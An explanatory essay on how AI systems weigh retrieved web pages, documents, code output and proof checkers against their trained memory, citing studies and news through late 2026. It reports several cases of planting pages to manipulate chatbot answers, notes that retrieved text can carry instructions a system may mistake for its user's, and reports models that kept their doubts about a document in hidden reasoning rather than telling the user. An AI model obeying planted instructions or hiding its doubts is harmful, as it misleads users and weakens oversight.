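Older figures are much worse. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. They gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries wrong, from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3, according to the passage that Social Media Today quotes. The researchers had chosen only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned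 the original among its first three results. The study tested whether the tools could find a known article, not whether they could answer a question, and those tools are now more than a year and a half old.

Chatbots with early search tools were also less likely to decline to answer. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of prompts about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood almost doubled, to 35 per cent.

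### Which pages the system picks

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 per cent of the domains cited in Google's overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query, although Google describes the overviews' sources as top web results. Fan-out probably explains much of this, since the missing domains may appear on the first page for one of the smaller searches.

Whether the overviews cite better or worse sources depends on which search results they are compared with. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public, the cited domains averaged 0.73 and the whole first page 0.61. But the first page includes many social media links near the bottom, which few people reach. The cited domains scored slightly lower than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that pages cited in the health overviews scored slightly lower than the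 top five results on four of six quality criteria. The overviews cited more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government sites.

Chatbots also cite state-controlled media. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found such sources in 35 per cent of answers to foreign-policy questions, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company's own AI model did the grading. That figure has no baseline, and in NPR's test the AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did.

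### How a model decides whom to believe

A model with a search engine can consult many more sources than a text-only model, but it still depends on testimony. When it looks up a monastery, it finds pages by people who say they have seen it, or who copied someone who said so. It has to judge those pages by cues it learned from other text.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured some of these cues. They gave 13 openly available models two tables about a fictional person, company or event that disagreed on one detail, for instance a date of birth. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources and recorded how far the model's probabilities moved:

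SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

A positive value means that the source named for answer A carried more weight than the source named for the alternative. The people, companies and events were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory. Eleven of the 13 models gave more weight to both government bodies and newspapers than to private individuals and social media users. All 13 gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But Schuster and colleagues could reverse the preference for institutions just by repeating the claim from the less credible source.

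These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, included some newer ones and tested whether models use the reliability information they can recognise. In each scenario, two observers contradicted each other, and the text said how often each had been right before. Zhang and colleagues asked the model which observer had the better record. In a separate run, they asked which account it supported, and then swapped the two records. Other scenarios varied the order of the reports and whether they rested on independent observations. The table gives the share of correct answers about the records, followed by the change in the model's choices in percentage points.

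| Model | Identifies the better record | Swapping the records | Independence | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

All six models could tell which observer had been right more often. GPT-6 Sol then followed that observer every time, while Qwen3.8-27B made the same choices even when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol's low independence score may not mean that it ignores independence, because other cues can have little measurable effect on a model that always follows the better record. Most of these scenarios have no single correct answer, so the numbers describe habits, not mistakes. The habits can change. Zhang and colleagues increased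 the effect of the records on two other Qwen models by 39 and 47 points by adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the same facts.

Real web pages rarely come with a record of how often their publisher has been right, so a model has to rely on names, wording and whatever it learned about the site in training. It may also have fewer cues than a human visitor. People judge a site's trustworthiness partly by its appearance, according to *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), a test built on 2,208 paragraphs from web pages. The test left out appearance because most leading models at the time could not process images.

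### Copied, machine-written and planted pages

Copying makes a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a page making a claim is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. One such page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and three pages whose writers each checked the claim independently multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If two of the writers copied the first, the three pages together multiply the odds by only 4. A system that counts pages will be far too confident in that case, so the effect of repetition in the experiment with fictional sources is worrying. Copies also make it harder to trace a claim to its source. The Tow Center found that search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, as well as some links that the tools had made up.

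Language models make it easier to produce unreliable pages that chatbots may then retrieve. NewsGuard lists AI-generated content farms among the sources that chatbots failed to distinguish from credible outlets, and NPR reports that pro-Russian propagandists now use language models to produce more articles. If one model invents a fact and someone publishes it, another model may retrieve it and link to the page, even though the claim isn't based on any observation.

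Some pages are published so that searches will find them. One case in NPR's test concerned the claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to a 2025 report by the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a report. Someone had made a video that imitated the magazine's branding, and a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. The video used a respected publication's name, which is the kind of cue that models favour. Meta AI said that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

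People outside government can do this too. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a title he had made up. Landymore also reports figures from Podqi, a company that asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site, such as a copy of a real retailer's shop, in 15 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 per cent and Gemini in 4 per cent. More than half of the answers that showed such a site recommended it.

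Obscure subjects are the easiest targets, because few accurate pages compete with the planted one. Smaller brands fared worst in Podqi's test, and the political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This weakness partly offsets the gain from retrieval on rare facts. Retrieved text can also contain instructions, which the system may mistake for ones from its user.

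Retrieval can supply models with corrections as well as falsehoods. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, several models changed their answers and cited the fact checks, but the improvement was uneven. Grok first attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check appeared, its answer left out the quotation but included the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor.

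## When a document contradicts the model's memory, which one wins?

A search can return a page that disagrees with what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. In the narrow sense, the context contradicts parametric memory, as when a model remembers 63 Vietnamese provinces and a page lists 34. The term also covers two documents that contradict each other, and a memory that contradicts itself, so that the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. (Images and experimental data can conflict with memory too.)

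### What the evidence would justify

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives something to compare models with. Suppose a model's memory gives claim X a probability of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. A source that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not X is true, denies X. That denial is 19 times as likely if X is false as if X is true, so it divides the odds by 19:

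9/1 × 5/95 = 9/19, or a probability of about 32 per cent

A second source that is equally reliable and independent of the first divides the odds by 19 again, to 9/361, which is a probability of about 2 per cent. But if the second page only copies the first, as web pages often do, the probability should stay at 32 per cent.

If memory gives X a probability of 99.9 per cent, the same denial lowers it only to 98 per cent, so neither memory nor the document should always win. A model may have poorly calibrated memories and little idea of how reliable a source is, so nobody can expect it to match these figures. But whatever the figures, repeating or reordering the documents should make no difference, and a well-founded memory should be harder to overturn than a shaky one.

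### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models often ignored the document. They trained T5, a language model from Google, to answer questions using a retrieved passage. Then they took passages that had led to correct answers and replaced the name that answered the question. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Models trained on one set of questions gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time, and models trained on a set about news articles did so up to 75 per cent of the time. Many of the other answers didn't match the passage either.

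The models partly learned this habit in training. They relied more on memory when the passages they trained with were less relevant, presumably because such passages often lacked the answer. Longpre and colleagues then added passages with swapped names to the training set. On familiar questions, among responses that gave either the original or the swapped name, the share giving the original fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent.

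In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They first had each model answer a question and write down the background it remembered. When the researchers swapped a name in that background, the models mostly kept their answers. ChatGPT, for example, still named Washington as the US capital after reading that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. But the models usually changed their answers when given a fluent new passage that ChatGPT had written to support a different answer. Given two such passages and none supporting the original answer, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 3.7 per cent of its choices and GPT-4 in 8.9 per cent.

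Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of passage on the same models, so the difference between the passages probably explains much of the disagreement. Swapping one name leaves other clues to the old answer in the passage, such as the monument.

Given one passage for each side, ChatGPT kept its answer in 43.0 per cent of its choices and GPT-4 in 65.4 per cent. It seems premature to call this confirmation bias, as Xie and colleagues do, because two equally reliable sources that contradict each other cancel out, and the model should then fall back on its memory. The supporting passage came from the model's own memory, so it added no new evidence, but the model had no way to detect that.

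The order of the passages also affects some models' answers, which is harder to defend. Llama2-7B kept its original answer 33.3 per cent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 per cent when the opposing passage came first, so it favoured the later passage. GPT-4's rate hardly changed with the order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence, so the direction of the bias probably varies between models or tests.

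### What the task asks for

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue that studies also disagree because they test different tasks. They identified claims that a model affirmed under several wordings, then gave the model passages that agreed with each claim, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. The tasks included copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, and answering only from memory.

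Conflict between the passage and the model's memory had little effect on copying, but it interfered with the other tasks even when the instructions specified which source to use. When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 per cent with an absurd one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory.

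The 33.7 per cent result shows that GPT-5.2 often failed to keep the passage out of its answer when told to do so. It doesn't show that plausible falsehoods fooled the model two times out of three, because Sun and colleagues took the plausible contradictions from questions with more than one acceptable answer and scored the model against its own earlier answer.

### Three proposed regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to fit these results into one scheme. When a model is given a single document, the document's coherence should matter most. When the model's own answer is also a candidate, the outcome should depend on how well the model has learned the fact. When the instructions name a source, the instructions should matter most.

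He tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each prompt contained one false sentence, for example one naming the wrong director. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

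| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The middle column doesn't show the difference between famous and obscure subjects. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6 per cent of the questions about subjects with few Wikipedia readers, but only 71.0 per cent of those about popular ones. Four of the five models showed a clear gap of this kind. The gap fits the Bayesian standard, assuming that models remember famous subjects more reliably.

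*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites a finding from a test called DynamicQA that documents were less effective at updating facts on which a model's memory was divided, although a divided memory should be easier to overturn. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect using the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found none. He suggests that edits matter more for facts that change over time. The edit count may also be a poor measure, since it covers the whole entry rather than the fact in question.

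His study is a single-author preprint. It never compares coherent with incoherent documents, so the claim about coherence rests on earlier work. One of the contradictions it sets out to resolve is between a paper by Xie and colleagues and another paper, but its reference list gives both the same identifier. The discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6 per cent, while the table gives 71.0.

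The results for the third regime are also hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues. GPT-5.5 almost always ignored the false sentence when instructed to, but GPT-5.2 often followed a plausible passage despite a similar instruction. Both the models and the documents differed. A bare sentence is probably much easier to ignore than a realistic passage, so the effect of an instruction may depend on how realistic the document is.

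### How far the regimes hold up

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller published *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) four months later. Some of their results bear on the three regimes, although they don't cite the scheme and didn't set out to test it. They gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", then varied the wording, the surrounding text and the subject.

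The claim about coherence was fairly well supported. Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. But coherence may not fully explain the increase. For Pythia-2.8B, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect.

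The prompt's wording mattered more than coherence. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. The document, the fact and the model were the same in both cases, so the three regimes do not predict such a large change. In addition, 17 of the 31 models gave the remembered capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, although the prompt contained only one source and the model had not yet answered.

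These models had at most 32 billion weights and completed raw text without the usual chat format, so we can infer little about commercial chatbots from the exact figures. Still, the figures are a good reason to distrust any single number for how strongly a model favors its memory over a document.

### When the same claim appears twice

Fouilhé and colleagues also repeated the false sentence. With one extra copy, Pythia models of every size preferred the false capital in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. By the Bayesian standard, the copy should have changed nothing. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage increased reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation did, and sometimes more. Repetition helped when the task was to follow the passage. When the task called for both answers, the remaining errors tended to favour the answer that appeared more often.

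Rewording a claim can have a similar effect. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh separate arguments for the other side. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' answers with exact Bayesian ones, reports that a warning in the prompt can also make models give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

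### What happens inside the model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, and the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Fouilhé and colleagues did this conversion after every layer. The probabilities of the remembered capital and the false one separated clearly only in the second half of the stack.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that the choice between memory and context corresponds to a single direction in these lists of numbers. By shifting the numbers along it, they could make a model favour one or the other. A direction they found using simple factual conflicts also worked on more complex tasks with retrieved documents. They interpret it as a general preference for outside information. If they are right, the direction controls how strongly the model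 favours documents in general, rather than reflecting a judgement about whether a particular document is reliable.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model that determine which source wins. Jeripity Venkata cites work that found separate "memory heads" and "context heads" among the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. But according to Fouilhé and colleagues, a later study found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

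Developers can also adjust the balance when the model generates its answer. One family of methods runs the model with and without the document and combines the two sets of probabilities:

p(y) ∝ p(y | with document)^λ × p(y | without document)^(1−λ)

If λ is 1, this gives the model's ordinary answer with the document, and a larger λ amplifies the document's effect. If a model has correctly lowered the probability of X from 90 to 32 per cent, setting λ to 2 makes the odds (9/19)² ÷ 9 and lowers the probability to 2 per cent, exactly as if a second independent source had denied X. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, object that such methods overwrite correct memories when the document is wrong. No fixed λ works for both correct and incorrect documents, so they adjust the balance according to signs of conflict between document and memory.

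### True news that looks false

The same calculation explains how a model can reject a true report about something that happened after its training cutoff. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina, who were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2025 and the model gives "Argentina are the world champions" a probability of 99.9 per cent, which was reasonable then. If it still uses that figure today, a report of Spain's victory from a source that is right 95 per cent of the time will lower the probability only to 98 per cent, and the model will call the report false.

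The starting figure is wrong because it ignores the time since the cutoff. A model that allowed for another World Cup might give Argentina a 15 per cent chance of having kept the title, and the same report would lower that to about 1 per cent. A wrong idea of the date can also make the source look less reliable. If the model assumes it is still 2025, an article dated July 2026 looks like fiction or a trick, and a source that is right only half the time doesn't change the odds at all.

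Today's date is an even simpler case, because people always use a model after its training text ends. A model that takes the date from that text will guess too early and may dispute a correct date from the user. Stating the date in the prompt helps, but perhaps not completely, since telling models the year hardly changed the verb tenses they used.

None of the conflict experiments above was designed to test how models handle true news from after their cutoff, so they don't show how often current chatbots reject it. More independent reports should help, and three of them would bring even the 99.9 per cent down to about 13 per cent.

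### Obeying a document without believing it

A model that gives a document's answer may only be doing what the task requires, since someone who asks what a contract says wants to know that even if the contract is wrong. When Jeripity Venkata's false sentence came just before the question, the models may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time in that case. When it was told to use its own knowledge, with the sentence still in the prompt, the rate fell to 7.6 per cent, so the sentence had evidently not replaced what the model remembered. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek V3 still gave the false answer 70.8 per cent of the time, and the test doesn't show whether the sentence had overridden its memory or the model was just bad at following the instruction.

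Models can also apply their own knowledge when they should only follow instructions. In an example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o had to check an answer about treating toothache at home against a reference answer. Both answers said yes, but the one being graded also repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, which would be sensible in response to a patient's question but wasn't part of the grading task.

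In most ordinary uses, a model could follow the document and mention the disagreement. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five recent models do this. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model usually answered correctly, and generated documents supporting a wrong answer. They also used two older sets of conflicts. The models usually chose the document's answer, except on one of the older sets, whose claims were more obviously false. Only about a third of responses told the user about the conflict. GPT-5.4 did so most often.

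Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their original answer. But some, most visibly Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, mentioned it and still adopted the document's answer. Gemini and the two openly available models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. When the conflict appears only in the reasoning, the user sees the document's claim without the model's doubt about it.

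The researchers then put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the document's claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. All five models were less likely to mention a conflict when the document was more plausible. The rate fell from nearly 100 per cent for the least plausible documents to roughly 25 per cent for the most plausible, which users are also least likely to question.

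## What does running code or reading an instrument add?

A model that searches the web gets more of what people have written. Running a program can give it a result that nobody has written down, because the program computes the result from its inputs. An instrument such as a thermometer can supply a fact that was not in those inputs.

### Predicting an answer and computing it

Suppose a user asks how many Fridays fall on the 13th in 2026. A text-only model may reproduce the dates from an article in its training data. Otherwise it has to work through the year in writing, starting from Tuesday 13 January. January has 31 days, so 13 February falls three weekdays later, on a Friday, and the model continues this way to December. It predicts each step, and one mistake can put the 13th of every later month on the wrong weekday.

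A model that can run code can write one line of Python instead:

`sum(date(2026, m, 13).weekday() == 4 for m in range(1, 13))`

The interpreter, the software that carries out the program, checks the twelve months and returns 3 (13 February, 13 March and 13 November).

The 4 stands for Friday, because this function numbers the days starting with Monday as 0. If the model writes 5, the program runs without an error but counts Saturdays instead. It returns 1, because the only 13th that falls on a Saturday in 2026 is in June. The mistake is easy to make, since a closely related Python function numbers Friday as 5.

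Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether the model chose the right calculation for the question. Even the correct line works only for some questions. Python applies the modern calendar to every year, so for London in 1700, when Britain still used the older Julian calendar, the same line would use the wrong weekdays, and the interpreter would again report no error.

Systems that divide the work this way go back to 2022. The usual method at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, including any arithmetic, in ordinary language. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) noted in *PAL* that models often got the arithmetic wrong even after breaking a problem down correctly. In their method, Program-Aided Language Models, the model writes the steps as a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. Using Codex, a model for writing code,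 the method scored 15 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, than the much larger PaLM-540B did with chain-of-thought prompting. The two systems used different models, so the interpreter may not account for the whole gap.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, separated reasoning from computation in much the same way. They report an average gain of around 12 per cent over chain of thought on eight sets of questions, three of them about finance.

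### Does code put new solutions within reach?

A code interpreter prevents slips in arithmetic. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that code lets a model reach solutions that are impossible or impractical in text alone.

Their first proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input comes up again. If a solution requires the string for some input, a model connected to the box can get it with one call. The same model without the box has to guess:

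q(y\*) = p(y\*) × 2⁻ᵐ

Here y\* is a complete correct solution, p is the probability that the model generates it with the tool, and q is the probability without the tool. For a 20-bit string, the text-only model is about a millionth as likely to generate y\* as the model with the tool.

The arithmetic is right, but the example is unlike most programs. The oracle's string is random, so nobody could work it out, but a text-only model could in principle follow the public rules of multiplication or the calendar line by line. The proof therefore applies better to a lookup in a private database than to a calculation in Python.

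Lin and Xu's argument about length applies better to calculations. A program that counts the Fridays falling on the 13th over 400 years (there are 688) is only slightly longer than the one above. Written out, the same method takes 4,800 steps, or 48,000 tokens at ten tokens a step. That is nearly three times the limit Lin and Xu set for answers in their experiments. They conclude that for any token limit, some problems are large enough that a method fits within the limit as a program but not as written steps.

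This conclusion is based on token counts and ignores running time, but a three-line program that tries every combination may never finish. It also assumes that the data can reach the program without passing through the context. Lin and Xu's example of a system of 1,000 equations has a million coefficients. If the user has to type them all into the prompt, the model with the interpreter runs out of context too.

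The theorem also compares methods rather than answers. The calendar repeats exactly every 400 years, so a text-only model asked about 4,000 years could do the count for 400 and multiply by ten. Lin and Xu's definitions treat that as a different strategy, which the proof doesn't rule out. The proof requires only that the model has some chance, however small, of writing the right program, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will pick weekday 4.

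Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, to use Python while solving maths problems. They then compared it with the plain model on 512 hard competition problems, giving each model 256 attempts per problem. The model with Python solved 82 per cent of the problems, and the plain model solved 68 per cent. Only the model with Python solved 15.4 per cent of the 512 problems, while only the plain model solved 1.8 per cent. On first attempts, the model with Python scored 51 per cent and the plain model 36 per cent.

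The model with Python had also received extra training, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that such training without tools tends to improve first attempts, but not the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer also favours Python, because it takes fewer tokens than reasoning in text, so a text-only model with a higher limit might narrow the gap somewhat.

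The interpreter improved results by about nine percentage points even on the problems least suited to direct computation. One published solution, to a problem about polygons that fit inside a circle, suggests how. The model reasoned its way to an equation, then ran a program that tested 10,000 pairs of numbers and returned a count of 940. The program counted a pair only if an expression changed sign between the ends of an interval, a test that misses solutions when the expression crosses zero twice in between. That never happens for this equation, so 940 is correct, but the same program could have returned a wrong total for another equation without reporting an error.

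### Tests that pass wrong code and fail right code

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Checking that the program returns 3 for 2026 exposes the weekday mistake, but checking that it returns 1 for 2022 does not, because the 13th fell on a Friday once and on a Saturday once that year. If the model also writes the test and has the same misconception about weekdays, it may set the expected result for 2026 to 1, and the wrong program will pass.

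Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers long used to compare their models, with automated tests to check each fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder explains that some tests required particular implementation details, and others checked functions that the task never mentioned. A test of the Friday program could also reject a correct program if it required a function name that the task hadn't specified.

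The Decoder reports that 59.4 per cent of all the benchmark's tasks are flawed, which is too high. OpenAI audited only the problems that models often failed, where flawed tests are more likely. The audit found that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, are flawed, and there may be more among the problems it didn't cover.

OpenAI also found, according to The Decoder, that three models had memorised some of the original fixes: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2. This makes the flawed tests worse than random noise. A model that remembers the original fix will pass a test that demands the original's details, while a model that works out a different correct fix may fail. The score then partly measures parametric memory, although the tests do run real code. (Developers also use automated tests to reward models during training, so a bad test can shape a model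 as well as misjudge it.)

### Proof assistants

A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Proof assistants such as Lean let a computer check such proofs. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the software, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, applying the same rules whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable chatbot wrote the proof.

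The kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages. They can run the same proof through all of them, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so people have to read the statement themselves. For example, someone could prove in Lean that exactly one month of 2026 has a 13th with weekday number 5, counting from Monday as 0. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but day 5 in that numbering is Saturday, so the result would be the wrong answer to a question about Fridays. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) notes that when models translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, the software can verify a proof but not the correctness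 of the translation.

### What happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. For these, a computer has checked the proof of the formal statement, but people still need to check that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The other results are supported only by arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors. An earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's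 *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean proof of every result.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). The error rate can't be estimated from three withdrawals out of 722, because reviewing hundreds of difficult papers takes far longer than a few weeks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean check.

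Some mathematicians find the new results useful before anyone has confirmed them. One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The proof is still unverified, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report of late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof. If the proof is wrong, work that relies on it may fail too, as the two dependent manuscripts did in October.

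A Lean proof also does not show that the written argument that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

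Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5, and it reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the proof works are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

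A proof can pass Lean's proof checker even if its formal statement is weaker than the problem requires. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. This is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. The post is a polemic, but rerunning the checker cannot answer its objection, which is about what the theorem states. According to a follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists whom OpenAI asked to assess the work mainly checked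 that the Lean code matched the written claims, which does not answer the objection either.

By contrast, it was easy to check what had been proved in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. But its final statement is short and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where specialists had examined it.

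A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers read an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and no unproved assumptions.

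This is much stronger evidence than a written proof of that length, because people have to trust only a short statement and a few small programs. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The check does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

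### Reading instruments and databases

Lin and Xu extend their oracle argument to databases and physical environments, whose responses depend on conditions the model cannot see. Suppose a cold store's thermometer is equally likely to show any of 200 values. A guess would be right one time in 200, but a model with access to the thermometer can get the reading in one call.

The argument shows only that the model could not have produced the reading by itself. A broken thermometer that returns random numbers gives readings that are even harder to guess than a working one's, so it meets Lin and Xu's condition at least as well. They are right that noise does not affect their conclusion, which is about what texts a model can generate, not whether those texts are true. A reading is evidence about the cold store only if it varies with the temperature there.

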